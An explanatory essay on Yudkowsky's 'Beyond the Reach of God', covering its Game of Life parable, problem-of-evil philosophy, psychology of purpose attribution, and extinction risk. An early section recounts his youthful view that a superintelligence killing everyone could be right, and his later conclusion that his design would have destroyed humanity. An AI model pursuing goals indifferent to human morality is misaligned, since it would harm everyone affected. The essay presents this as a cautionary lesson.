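# "Beyond the Reach of God": Yudkowsky's Game of Life parable of an indifferent universe

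## What is "Beyond the Reach of God", and why was it written?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted the essay *Beyond the Reach of God* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 October 2008. He asks the reader to picture a world that runs on rules as simple as those of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Its rules do not favor good outcomes over terrible ones, and nobody steps in when things go horribly wrong. Yudkowsky thinks our world is like this. He also thinks that many atheists still reason as if some disasters could not happen, and that anyone who works on preventing human extinction must give up that belief.

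At the time, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had co-founded it in 2001, according to the Alignment Forum's page on him. His main subject there was "Friendly AI", his name for an artificial intelligence that would reliably act for humanity's good. He was also blogging at Overcoming Bias and planned to turn the material into a book, according to a biographical page from those years at Global Catastrophic Risks. The posts, known as the Sequences, moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he helped start in 2009, and were published as the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015. The book version of the essay, hosted on the website Read the Sequences, differs from the post only in minor wording.

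LessWrong lists the essay as the eleventh of Yudkowsky's twelve posts in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series about his own errors. The series began on 15 September 2008 with *My Childhood Death Spiral* and ended the day after this essay. An older list on the LessWrong Wiki has the same posts except this one. The omission is understandable, since most of the essay is about the universe and only a little is about Yudkowsky. But he presents it as the lesson of the earlier posts, and his reasons for writing it are hard to understand without them.

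### The earlier optimism

Yudkowsky writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up believing that scientists and engineers had produced most of what is good in modern life, and that people who fretted about new technology had usually been wrong. He felt that humanity's future was safe even if individual people were not, or as he put it, "Lives could be lost, but not the Future." Unlike some teenagers, he did not think himself immortal, and he was even reluctant to learn to drive.

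In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky was arguing with other enthusiasts about molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for engineering of machines that build things atom by atom. They thought it would be easy to defend against its misuse. Yudkowsky disagreed, and while arguing he realized for the first time that intelligent life from Earth might not survive. This barely changed his plans. He still wanted to build a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, as fast as possible, but now his reason was that it had to arrive before the nanotechnology did.

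His hurry rested on an argument that he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is some probability *p* that life has no meaning. In that case every outcome has a utility of zero, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. When we compare two actions by expected utility, the average utility of their possible outcomes weighted by probability, the meaningless case adds *p* × 0 to both. It therefore drops out, and we may act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so they should build something clever enough to discover it. If a critic objected that a superintelligence might kill everyone, the young Yudkowsky's answer was that either killing everyone would be right, or nothing was right and the critic had no grounds to object.

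The older Yudkowsky finds two errors in this argument. The term would also cancel if every outcome had utility 100, so the cancellation doesn't depend on the utility being zero. His younger self had treated utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it only ranks them against each other. He had also assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly well and have no motive to follow it.

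Yudkowsky lost the assumption around 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot depended on a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced a particular outcome. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes comparing this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and seeing that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process. Which region the future ends up in depends on the process's target, and the target can be anything. He concluded that his 1997 AI design, so far as it was coherent enough to judge, would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

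*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated 30 September 2008 on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, is the post immediately before *Beyond the Reach of God* in the series. In it, Yudkowsky says he missed this for six years because he had never believed, strongly enough to act on it, that the future could really go wrong. Each time he admitted one danger, he still assumed that the future would be safe once that danger was dealt with. He admitted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but thought that if humanity survived, the coming superintelligence would be too smart to go bad. Later he admitted that someone would have to work to make the superintelligence friendly, but did not feel that the work might fail. He compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. The teenager would agree that a crash could kill him, but the possibility doesn't change what he does.

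In late 2002, Yudkowsky realized that, in his words, "Nature was allowed to kill me". A person could follow the rules of science, mean well, run the best available project and have an excellent argument for taking a risk, and the risk could still kill everyone. Good reasons for stepping on a patch of ground don't affect whether there is a landmine under it. He decided that the only policy that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to go ahead until he knew the ground was safe.

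This account is Yudkowsky's recollection of events from about five to eleven years earlier, and he had a lesson to draw from them. He admits that he could not bear to reread his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events. (The LessWrong Wiki puts the final change of mind in 2003.) The dates matter less to the essay than the fact that his evidence for how common the mistake is comes largely from introspection. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he suggests that other AI researchers feared losing a race to their rivals far more vividly than they feared killing everyone by their own error, but he also grants that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking".

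### The essay from beginning to end

Yudkowsky opens by saying that he invented the thought experiment "to smash my own optimism". He advises readers who think people should keep their biases because biases make them happy to stop there, unless they have "something to protect", which may be only their own life. Late in the essay he explains that dwelling on how fragile life is will not make anybody happier, so a person who values happiness above everything should think about it just long enough to take a few precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, buying health insurance and perhaps sending an occasional cheque to an organisation that works on existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered, while a worldwide tyranny that could never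 end might count even if everyone survived its founding.

Yudkowsky then recalls growing up in an Orthodox Jewish family and praying for the boy next door. The God of his childhood did not do everything people asked. Nobody expected Him to fetch a lemonade from the refrigerator, which a good parent wouldn't do either. But few loving parents, however much they want a self-reliant child, would let a toddler walk under a car, and a child who really believes in God assumes that God also draws a line somewhere. The clearest example of something beyond that line is true death, the complete destruction of a mind. Yudkowsky calls a world with such a line the God-universe.

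Yudkowsky next asks whether someone could escape this God by simulating a world of people on a computer and tormenting them. They could not, because God would reach into the machine and alter its transistors. Yudkowsky therefore drops the computer and asks only what would follow mathematically from a given starting state and rules. No one checks the results in this what-if universe. Animals there may suffer with no way to improve their lives, diseases teach nobody a lesson, and the equivalent of Genghis Khan can murder a million people and die content.

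Yudkowsky then says that the real world is the what-if universe, and addresses people who share his disbelief in God but still think as believers do. They may trust in democracy, technology, or the long upward trend of history, convinced that it cannot lead to anything really bad, at least not without some compensation. Or they may insist that a catastrophe as large as the Second World War must have had causes larger than one man. He suspects that their arguments rest on an unspoken feeling that certain things are "not allowed".

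The essay then turns briefly to cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people have been dying permanently for thousands of years when a trick that sounds stupid could have saved some of them, and a programmer who signs a few papers and buys life insurance may live into the far future "while Einstein rots in a grave". Yudkowsky picks this case because it is ridiculous as well as terrible, and a God with a sensible plan would permit neither. Nobody has shown that cryonics works, and readers who doubt it will find this the least persuasive part of the essay, but the example only requires that it could work.

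The rest of the essay addresses people who intend to take on a problem that could kill them, or everyone. Understanding the situation would not have helped a twelfth-century peasant, who could do nothing to escape annihilation. The challenges people face in nature are not matched to their skill, and Yudkowsky says the same is true for whole planets. He describes what such people face as "absolute, utter, exceptionless neutrality", meaning that the laws of nature favor neither good nor bad outcomes.

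Yudkowsky offers some hope. Humans cannot change physics, but they can arrange matter to provide protections, which he pictures as guardrails and padding. If things go well, the part of the universe that present actions can still affect might become fairer, and children might one day burn a finger without being at risk of getting killed by a car. A superintelligence could handle problems where a single failure means death. But someone has to build it first, and "building an adult is itself an adult challenge", one that humanity has had no safe way to practice. Yudkowsky ends by asking, without answering, what a child should do, and what rules it should follow, to solve an adult problem.

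Within four days he had posted *On Doing the Impossible*, *Make an Extraordinary Effort* and *Shut up and do the impossible!*, as the GreaterWrong archive shows, and all three link back to this essay. Readers reacted differently to its mixture of gloom and ambition. When LessWrong reran the post in September 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] Beyond the Reach of God*, one reader called it perhaps his favourite of Yudkowsky's essays and said he had met far too many atheists who still thought as if God existed. He also found Yudkowsky's stated intention to "fix the universe" completely insane.

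### The Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life runs without players on a square grid that has no edges. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it at a side or a corner. At each step, all the cells update at once according to how many living neighbours they have. A dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, a living cell with two or three stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

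A two-by-two block of living cells shows how the rule works. Each cell has the other three as living neighbours, so it stays alive. Twelve dead cells surround the block. The four at the corners touch one living cell each, and the other eight touch two each. None has the three living neighbours it would need to come alive, and cells further out have no living neighbours at all. The next state is therefore identical to the first, as is every state after it.

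Yudkowsky's one-line summary of the rule is that cells with three living neighbours "stay alive", cells with two stay the same, and all others die. Taken literally, this leaves out births, without which no pattern could ever grow or move. In a row of three living cells, for example, the middle one has two living neighbours and survives, while the two at the ends have one each and die. Under the real rule, the dead cells directly above and below the middle one each have three living neighbours and come alive, so the row becomes a column, then a row again, and so on for ever. Without births, only the middle cell would remain, and it would die one step later. Changing "stay alive" to "are alive" corrects the sentence, and the error doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument.

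Births also make Life capable of computation. A system is Turing-complete, after the mathematician Alan Turing, if it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting pattern and enough room and time. Conway worked out that Life has this property soon after inventing it, and he published the construction with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* in 1982. It relies on gliders, patterns of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and on larger patterns that fire off gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. If the message crosses a steady stream at the right angle and time, each glider in the message destroys one in the steady stream, and each gap lets one through. The steady stream then carries the message with every 1 and 0 swapped, which is one of the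 basic operations of a computer. Other collisions supply the remaining operations, and movable blocks serve as memory. In 2000 Paul Rendell built a complete working Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, as a Life pattern.

Yudkowsky needs this result because his hypothetical universe must contain someone who can suffer, and a grid of blocks and blinking rows does not. If Life can carry out any computation, it can simulate any physics that a computer could, including, he supposes, one with conscious beings in it. (That last step depends on a view of minds that some of his readers rejected.) The law of such a world is only three sentences long, so a reader can check that it says nothing about suffering. Even so, there is no general way to predict what will happen from the law and the starting pattern. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether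 it will ever stop. Because Life can imitate any program, no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

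## How does the Game of Life argument work, and what does it show?

Yudkowsky doesn't number the steps that take him from the God-universe to the what-if universe, but they are roughly these:

1. There is some degree of horror that a good God would not allow, even if people disagree about where the line is.
2. If someone programmed a Game of Life in which a conscious being suffered endless torture for no reason, God would therefore alter the computer.
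3. We can also ask what the rule of Life would produce from that starting pattern. This is a question of mathematics, and God cannot change the answer unless He can make contradictions true.
4. The rule only counts living neighbours, so the answer may include the helpless animals, the pointless diseases and the contented Genghis Khan. His victims, however innocent, escape only if the right cells happen to be alive or dead.
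5. Our own world looks like this answer. Innocent people die of disease, some murderers die content, and the known laws of physics make no exception for either.
6. We should therefore reason as inhabitants of the what-if universe, and expect no protection except what those laws happen to produce.

The argument depends largely on the difference between running a program, which God could interrupt, and asking what the program would do. A few cells are enough to illustrate this difference.

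### A worked example

The stable two-by-two block occupies cells (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where the first coordinate increases to the right and the second increases upwards. We can add one living cell either at (2,0), against the block's right side, or at (2,2), where it touches only the top right corner.

| Step | Living cells, with the extra cell at the side | Living cells, with the extra cell at the corner |
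|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,2) |
| 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (2,0), (2,1), (1,−1) | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2) |
| 2 | (0,0), (2,0), (1,−1) | no change |
| 3 | (1,0), (1,−1) | no change |
| 4 | none | no change |

When the extra cell is at the side, the block's two right-hand cells each have four living neighbours, so they die. Two nearby dead cells have exactly three, so they come alive. The board still has five living cells, but they are too spread out to last, and the number falls to three, then two, then zero.

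When the extra cell is at the corner, only the block's top right cell has four living neighbours. It dies, and so does the extra cell, which has only one. Again two dead cells come alive, but this time the result is a ring of five cells around a dead centre, which Life players call a boat. Each of its cells has two or three living neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three, so the boat lasts forever. Nothing in the rule favours the boat over the empty board.

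Someone could save the dying pattern by adding a cell. After three steps, only (1,0) and (1,−1) are alive. Adding a living cell at (0,0) at that point would produce a new block one step later, and that block would also last forever. This rescue would work on a real board, but it would not change the fact that the rule alone always turns the original five cells into an empty board after four steps.

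Few theists would think this diminishes God's power. In *The Problem of Evil*, the Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005) takes omnipotence to mean the ability to do anything that is not intrinsically impossible, so even an omnipotent being cannot draw a round square.

### Could Life contain a mind?

Yudkowsky relies on Life's Turing-completeness to argue that the game could contain the Khan and his victims. Kun (2011), in *Additional Patterns*, lists arithmetic, simulating the Game of Life and doing the work of a web browser among the things a Turing-complete system can do. None of these involves suffering, and an early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the step from Turing-completeness to a sentient being a leap in logic.

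He had a point, because the step needs two further premises. The first is that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose denies this because he thinks human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate. The second is that a perfect reproduction of a brain would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle denies this, arguing that a simulated brain need not feel anything, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Another commenter defended the second premise by appealing to the "anti-zombie principle", the view that something physically just like a person could not lack a person's inner life. Many philosophers accept both premises, but neither follows from anything Conway proved about Life.

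A believer may also hold that minds need immaterial souls. One commenter argued that simulated people would then have no souls and could not suffer, so God would have no reason to interfere with the computer. He thought this made the essay a weak argument against theism, though still a good illustration of how terrible things can happen. Others replied that a God could exist in a universe where consciousness is purely physical, and that an omnipotent God could give souls to simulated people. Both replies are correct, but neither restores the argument, because if suffering requires a soul and only God supplies souls, He can prevent suffering in a simulation by not supplying any.

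One commenter accepts that Life could contain minds but raises a different objection. A conscious being would need an enormous starting pattern, perhaps terabytes, which would encode its own complicated rules for thinking and feeling. The commenter argues that we should examine those rules if we want to know whether the cruel can be happy. Perhaps nobody could build a tyrant who felt no gloom about his crimes, but we can't find that out from Conway's rule, because the same mind could run on any other Turing-complete system.

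The commenter did not think this likely. Another reader answered that such a limit, if it existed, would be a fact about people and societies rather than the basic laws. That seems right, so we can look for the limit in history, though the evidence there is not encouraging. Van Inwagen (1988), in *The Magnitude, Duration, and Distribution of Evil*, has an imaginary sceptic complain that many tyrants have died in bed, and does not deny it.

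### Does anyone suffer in a mathematical world?

If Life can contain minds and God has stopped the cruel program, the answer to the mathematical question still describes someone in torment. It is unclear whether that person feels anything.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, implies that they do. He starts with a simulated person, whose experiences would be the same whether the computer ran quickly or slowly, and whether it stored its numbers in binary or in Roman numerals. An outsider needs a way to translate the computer's states into events in the simulated world, and Moravec sees no principled limit on how elaborate the translation may be. With a large enough table, someone could read the history of a whole world from the ticking of a clock. The computer then seems to contribute nothing, so Moravec leaves it out. He concludes that possible worlds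 exist in the way Plato thought numbers do, and that ours is "simply the particular abstract world that happens to contain us". On this view, the suffering in a simulation, or even in a novel, already existed, and the author only looks at it.

If Moravec is right, altering the computer saves no one and only stops outsiders from seeing the victim. There would then be suffering that God could not reach, even in a universe He created and watched over. He would still be omnipotent in van Inwagen's sense, but He could not guarantee that nothing sufficiently awful ever happens to anybody. If Moravec is wrong, the victims in the mathematical answer feel nothing because they don't exist, and the what-if universe only illustrates life without a protector.

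Moravec's view is hard to accept. It implies that there are conscious minds in the heat of a rock, as he admits. It also implies that every possible torment exists whatever anyone does, so nobody can reduce the total. He answers that our choices still determine which world we go on to live in, and that cruelty to real people matters more than cruelty in a book because its consequences for our own future are harder to undo. But this makes the wrongness of torture depend on its effects on the torturer and onlookers, when most people would say it depends on its effects on the victim.

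Yudkowsky did not go that far. When a commenter suggested that the what-if universe might be all there is, he said that he had considered the idea and found problems with it. The fact that we can't doubt a piece of mathematics doesn't explain how or why it exists. The idea also doesn't explain why we live in an orderly universe with orderly memories, since there are many more ways for a world to be disordered than orderly.

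Another commenter responded to the problem of order by quoting an argument from Alastair Malcolm. Malcolm describes every world by a string of ones and zeros and considers all strings of some great length. A world that takes *k* digits to specify leaves the remaining digits free, so it appears in one string out of every 2<sup>*k*</sup>. A world that takes ten fewer digits appears 1,024 times as often, so we should expect to find ourselves in a world with simple laws and no flying rabbits. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that every string counts equally, and nobody knows whether that is true.

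Whatever we think of mathematical worlds, we can't use them to learn which universe we live in. The five cells vanish after four steps in the God-universe too, and a God could protect everyone who exists without changing any mathematical truth. The claim that nobody protects us has to be based on evidence from the actual world, and this part of Yudkowsky's argument is part of a much older debate about God and evil.

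### Free will and God's threshold

One commenter thought the essay added nothing to that debate. He summarized it as the claim that God cannot exist because bad things happen, and gave the standard reply that humans are to blame for evil because they abuse free will. Another reader answered that this excuses only moral evil, the harm people choose to do, and not natural evil such as disease. Yudkowsky's case includes both kinds, in the Khan and the diseases, so the free-will reply covers at most half of it.

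The free-will reply may cover less than half of the cases of evil. Van Inwagen's sceptic points out that God could have warned Abel not to turn his back on Cain without taking away Cain's freedom. Van Inwagen tries to extend the reply to natural evil. He suggests that the first humans, while they were united with God, could tell where an earthquake or tornado would strike and keep away, but lost this power when they rebelled. He calls this a "just-so story" and claims only that it is plausible. As he admits in the 2005 chapter, it doesn't account for the animals that died in agony before there were any humans.

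Van Inwagen separately argues that a world with animals like ours must either contain suffering on a similar scale or be "massively irregular", with God constantly interrupting the course of nature. The philosopher William Rowe, in *Peter van Inwagen on the Problem of Evil*, says van Inwagen's response depends on this assumption. This is a bold assumption about an omnipotent designer. Van Inwagen replies that people who think they could design a safer world have never tried to.

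Van Inwagen and Yudkowsky agree that God must draw a line somewhere, but van Inwagen adds that the line must be arbitrary. In his account, God lets people live with the results of their separation from Him so that they will see how badly they manage alone and want to return. This plan requires a world with many horrors, but no particular one. God could always prevent one more without spoiling the plan. But if He were obliged to do so each time, He would end up preventing them all, and the plan would fail.

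Van Inwagen compares God to an official who can shorten prison sentences. Ten years less a day deters crime as well as ten years does, so it seems the official should let a prisoner out a day early. But the same reasoning applies to the next day, and if it were repeated some 3,650 times, the prisoner would never go to prison. The official has to stop somewhere, and wherever he stops, one day less would have deterred crime as well. Van Inwagen thinks that asking for the smallest number of horrors God could have allowed is like asking for the smallest number of raindrops that would have kept nineteenth-century England fertile.

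Critics reply that a minimum can exist even if it is vague. No exact number of raindrops separates a fertile country from a desert, but some amounts are plainly more than enough. Van Inwagen accepts a version of this himself. If a fine of $25 is enough to stop illegal parking, a driver can't complain that it should have been $24.99, but he could complain about a fine of $5,000. The arbitrariness of the line can therefore explain why God did not prevent one more horror, but not why He allowed so many.

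Van Inwagen uses the parable of the Prodigal Son, who wastes his inheritance and comes home in misery. If the father had secretly hired gamblers to lose money to his son and guards to follow him through the streets, the son would have lived in an illusion and never come home. In the same way, he argues, constant invisible rescues would deceive people about their condition and remove their main reason for turning to God.

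This theology implies a world very like Yudkowsky's. Van Inwagen thinks that some horrors, such as a landslide that crushes a school bus, happen by chance and for no reason, and strike people regardless of what they deserve. God could have prevented them, and may secretly prevent others. Nobody could distinguish this world from the what-if universe within a human lifetime. The two differ after death, because van Inwagen believes that every human being has an eternal future. His God would never allow a person to be permanently destroyed, which is also Yudkowsky's clearest example of something a God would never permit. We can observe that people die, but not whether they have ceased to exist, so van Inwagen's theism is compatible with our world looking unprotected. For the same reason, almost nothing we could observe would count against it. Yudkowsky complains in the essay that a God who never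 intervenes, however bad things get, is an obvious attempt to avoid falsification. That complaint doesn't strictly apply to van Inwagen's God, who does intervene, but we still can't tell when.

### The hypothesis of indifference

The philosopher Paul Draper argued from suffering without deciding where God's threshold lies. In a 1989 article, "Pain and Pleasure", he compared theism with what he called the hypothesis of indifference, according to which neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from benevolent or malevolent acts by nonhuman persons. This is close to Yudkowsky's neutrality, but it allows for a creator who doesn't care about us.

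Draper asked which hypothesis would lead us to expect the pain and pleasure we find. Pain and pleasure mostly help animals survive and reproduce. A burn hurts, for example, so the animal pulls away. If no one arranged the world for our good or harm, we should expect this, since most other features of living things serve the same ends. We should also expect some useless agony, such as that of an animal trapped in a fire, because nobody would have removed it. But a good God would have moral reasons to care about pain whether or not it was useful. Draper concluded that the pain and pleasure we find are much more probable if indifference is true.

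This is evidence against theism, but not necessarily proof. Suppose someone first thinks theism is twenty times as probable as indifference, then decides that the facts about pain and pleasure are ten times as probable under indifference as under theism. She should divide twenty by ten and still think theism is twice as probable as indifference. She may also have other evidence on either side.

Philosophers disagree about whether Draper's comparison succeeds. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, traces the idea back to David Hume and rejects each of Draper's arguments. *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference* argues that the hypothesis explains pain and pleasure better than theism does and survives the criticisms of van Inwagen and William Alston. The comparison requires some idea of what a God would do, and many theists doubt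 that humans can know this. But Yudkowsky needs a comparison like this to persuade a believer. Yudkowsky asks whether the what-if universe is starting to sound familiar, and familiarity doesn't tell us how much more probable that universe is than its rival.

### Reasoning without a protector

Yudkowsky was mostly writing for people who had already given up God, so he had less need to prove atheism. When the commenter accused him of repeating the old argument from evil, another reader replied that the essay's point was "act as though God won't save you", not "there is no God". The reply better describes what the Game of Life contributes. It gives readers a world with only one law, which they can check for themselves, so that they notice when they are relying on a protection the law doesn't provide.

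Another commenter asked whether the world without God is the more dangerous one. Hitler had to build tanks before he could use them, which gave his enemies time to prepare, whereas a supreme being who became bored with humanity could abolish it at once. This is a fair warning about gods in general, but it doesn't apply to the God-universe, because Yudkowsky stipulates that its God is good. Fixed laws have the advantage that people can learn them and take precautions, but nothing guarantees that they will learn them in time. A new virus, for example, gives less warning than the building of tanks.

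A believer could accept much of this advice. Van Inwagen discusses a man who happens to be standing in the path of an avalanche. God might save him by a miracle, but if He always saved such people, He would be deceiving them about the world they live in. A believer therefore has the same reason as an atheist to keep off the slope. Van Inwagen is confident only about humanity as a whole, which he believes has an eternal future. The young Yudkowsky felt much the same about humanity, though he had no God to rely on.

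## Does the lack of any protection give a reason to worry about extinction?

Yudkowsky thinks that many people who have given up religion still share his younger self's confidence in humanity's future. *Beyond the Reach of God* also urges readers to take the possibility of extinction seriously, which needs different evidence from that claim about psychology. Unbelievers could be overconfident about a future that happens to be safe, or in great danger without being overconfident.

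### Do unbelievers think some disasters are "not allowed"?

Yudkowsky says that democracy, technology and historical progress are "sacred" to the unbelievers who trust them. Some assume, for example, that modern liberal democracies will never legalize torture. (US Justice Department lawyers had advised in 2002 that interrogators could lawfully waterboard a prisoner.) He says his own readers put the same trust in rationality if they think a rationalist who understood the danger would surely find a way out.

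One commenter thought he already knew all this, but the essay made him realize that deep down he still felt the future wasn't really at risk. His comment shows that at least one person made this mistake, but it can't show that the mistake is common, since people who recognize themselves in an essay are more likely to comment on it. Psychologists have come closer to measuring how common it is by asking non-believers whether the events in their lives happened for a reason.

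*Why did this happen to me?* (Banerjee and Bloom, 2014) reports three studies in which people who believed in God saw more purpose in life events than non-believers did, though some non-believers saw purpose too. People who were better at working out what others think and feel were also more likely to believe in fate and to find purposes behind events in their own lives. Banerjee and Bloom conclude that the tendency to see purpose comes partly from ordinary social thinking, not only from religious teaching. On this view, we are so used to looking for intentions in other people that we also look for them in events that have none.

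For *Meant to be*, Heywood and Bering (2014) interviewed people about important events in their lives. Heywood questioned 34 atheists and 34 believers from the United States and Britain by instant messenger in 2009, according to a passage from Bering's book *The Belief Instinct* that appears in *Underneath it all, do atheists believe things happen for a reason?* Half of the atheists (17) explained at least one event by its purpose, and about three-quarters (26) either did so or admitted feeling torn between such an explanation and a natural one. Bering's book, which came out before the paper, calls the difference between atheists and believers "statistically negligible", but the paper found that atheists gave significantly fewer purpose-based explanations. Americans and Britons did not differ, although Britain is less religious.

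A related study compared atheists with people who had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. According to Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events*, the atheists often insisted that an event had happened for no reason, while the people with Asperger's seldom did. The researchers inferred that the atheists had thought of a purpose and then rejected it. This is plausible, but an atheist used to arguing with believers might also deny a purpose because he expects the interviewer to be looking for one.

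These studies support part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. People can still feel that events have a purpose after they stop believing in anyone who could have given them one. But the interviews were about bereavements, jobs and other turning points in individual lives. A person may feel that losing a job was meant to be and still be terrified of nuclear war. Half of Heywood and Bering's atheists also gave no purposeful explanation. The studies make it more believable that many atheists feel extinction is "not allowed", but nobody was asked about extinction.

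### Do big events need big causes?

Yudkowsky also describes a feeling that "big effects need big causes", and psychologists have tested this more directly. In *Consequence-Cause Matching*, LeBoeuf and Norton (2010) gave students stories in which the same event had either large or small consequences, and asked them to choose the more likely cause of the event. They wrote the stories so that the consequences gave no evidence about the cause.

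In one experiment, 74 students read about the assassination of the president of a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper criticized the dead president, which provoked protests and terrorist attacks against Britain. Some students read that the British prime minister responded aggressively and set off a world war, while the others read that he responded peacefully and the attacks died down. Of the students who read about the war, 76% thought a conspiracy was a likelier cause of the assassination than a lone gunman, compared with 54% of those who read about the peaceful outcome. The prime minister's later decision could not have affected who planned the killing.

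Other experiments had similar results. In one, participants read about a student whose computer crashed the day before a paper was due. When the crash eventually cost him a job, 73% blamed a worldwide virus rather than a faulty fan, compared with 56% when his professor gave him an extension. In another, a disease spread through a zoo, and 36% blamed a bear rather than a rabbit when most of the animals died, compared with 20% when most survived. The effect was weaker in a version about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Among people who read that his death had prolonged the Vietnam War, 75% endorsed a conspiracy, compared with 64% of those who read that it had made no difference, and the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

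LeBoeuf and Norton suggest that people match causes to consequences partly because they want the world to be orderly and predictable, which is close to Yudkowsky's explanation. The effect is moderate, since the size of the consequences changed the answers of perhaps one participant in five, and more than half suspected a conspiracy even when peace followed. Outside the laboratory, large consequences often have large causes. The bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that a world war must have had deep causes, but historians may still have found such causes.

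### Would the war have happened without Hitler?

Yudkowsky's main example of a big event with a small cause is the Second World War. He asks how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier and a different sperm had fertilized the egg. Many people reply that someone else would have taken Hitler's place and the war would have happened much as it did, which Yudkowsky calls "an unreasonable belief". He gathered from his reading that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often against the advice of his generals, and he had heard of no empirical reason to doubt it. He concludes that people doubt it mainly because they refuse to accept a universe that makes so little sense.

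A commenter offered an empirical reason. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles was driving Europe towards another war. Hitler was then an obscure army informer, so the warning had nothing to do with him. The commenter compared Europe to a dry forest where many people were striking matches. Mussolini was a far more prominent match than Hitler at the time, and removing one match would have changed how the fire spread but probably not prevented it. He added that after 1945 the victors followed a policy much closer to the one Keynes had recommended, and Europe did not have another great war.

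This last point is weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons, the occupation of Germany and the Cold War also changed Europe after 1945. One correct prediction also doesn't show how likely the war was. But the commenter's reason for his belief did not depend on the universe being fair, and he agreed with the essay's general argument. He suggested Napoleon as a better example. He thought France might have avoided most of its twenty years of war without Napoleon, since no military strongman took power after the next French revolution, in 1830.

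Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that Germany would have been fine without Hitler, only that the century would have gone "substantially differently" and the war might not have happened. This claim is much easier to defend and is compatible with most of what the commenter said. Resentment in Germany may have made some war likely, but the war that killed tens of millions, and the murder of six million Jews, depended on who led the country. A different leader could also have been worse. One reader suggested that General Ludendorff would have taken over, and another mentioned the argument that Germany might have won if Hitler had not interfered with its strategy.

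To study how much individual leaders matter, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared countries whose leader was assassinated with countries whose leader survived an attempt. Luck often decides whether an assassin succeeds. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. If luck decides the outcome, the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the leader's death.

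NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?*, a summary of the research, reports that countries whose autocrat was killed were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than countries whose autocrat survived an assassination attempt. Killing democratic leaders had no such effect on institutions. Assassinations also intensified small conflicts but may have hastened the end of large ones.

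The results support Yudkowsky's narrower claim, at least for dictatorships. Whether a bullet kills a leader can change a country's institutions, and no law of history ensures that a successor will behave the same way. The results also suggest that the effect varies because democratic leaders work within institutions that outlast them. But a 13-point change means that other causes account for most of the outcome, and an average over many countries can't show whether Europe would have gone to war without Hitler.

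### From "allowed" to "likely"

A reader who no longer believes that anything protects humanity still does not know how likely extinction is. One commenter on the essay agreed that very bad things can happen for little reason, but wrote that "we still want positive arguments" before assigning large probabilities to the disasters Yudkowsky wanted people to worry about. The commenter was almost certainly Robin Hanson, the economist with whom Yudkowsky shared the blog, as Yudkowsky's reply begins "Robin, fair enough". But Yudkowsky added that no amount of argument would convince someone in the mode of "zettai daijobu da yo", Japanese for roughly "everything will definitely be all right".

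Both of them are right, as a short calculation shows. A prior is the probability we give a claim before weighing the evidence. Suppose our prior for some danger is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. We then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by 20, which gives 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. A second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to about 29%, and a third to about 89%.

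Yudkowsky's point is that someone who is certain the danger is not allowed starts with a prior of zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so no evidence can change her mind. This is why he thought the parable had to come before any argument about probabilities. He writes that people who can't picture even one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens "aren't yet ready to argue probabilities".

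Hanson's point is that the other reader's answer depends entirely on the numbers 1,000 and 20, and the parable supplies neither. It can move someone off zero, but it can't tell her where to go next. Neutral laws are compatible with small risks as well as large ones. As far as anyone knows, nothing in physics protects mammals, yet a typical mammal species lasts for about a million years. If humans faced only the same natural hazards, our risk of extinction would be about 1 in 10,000 per century. (Joe Carlsmith later made much of this difference between possible and probable danger.)

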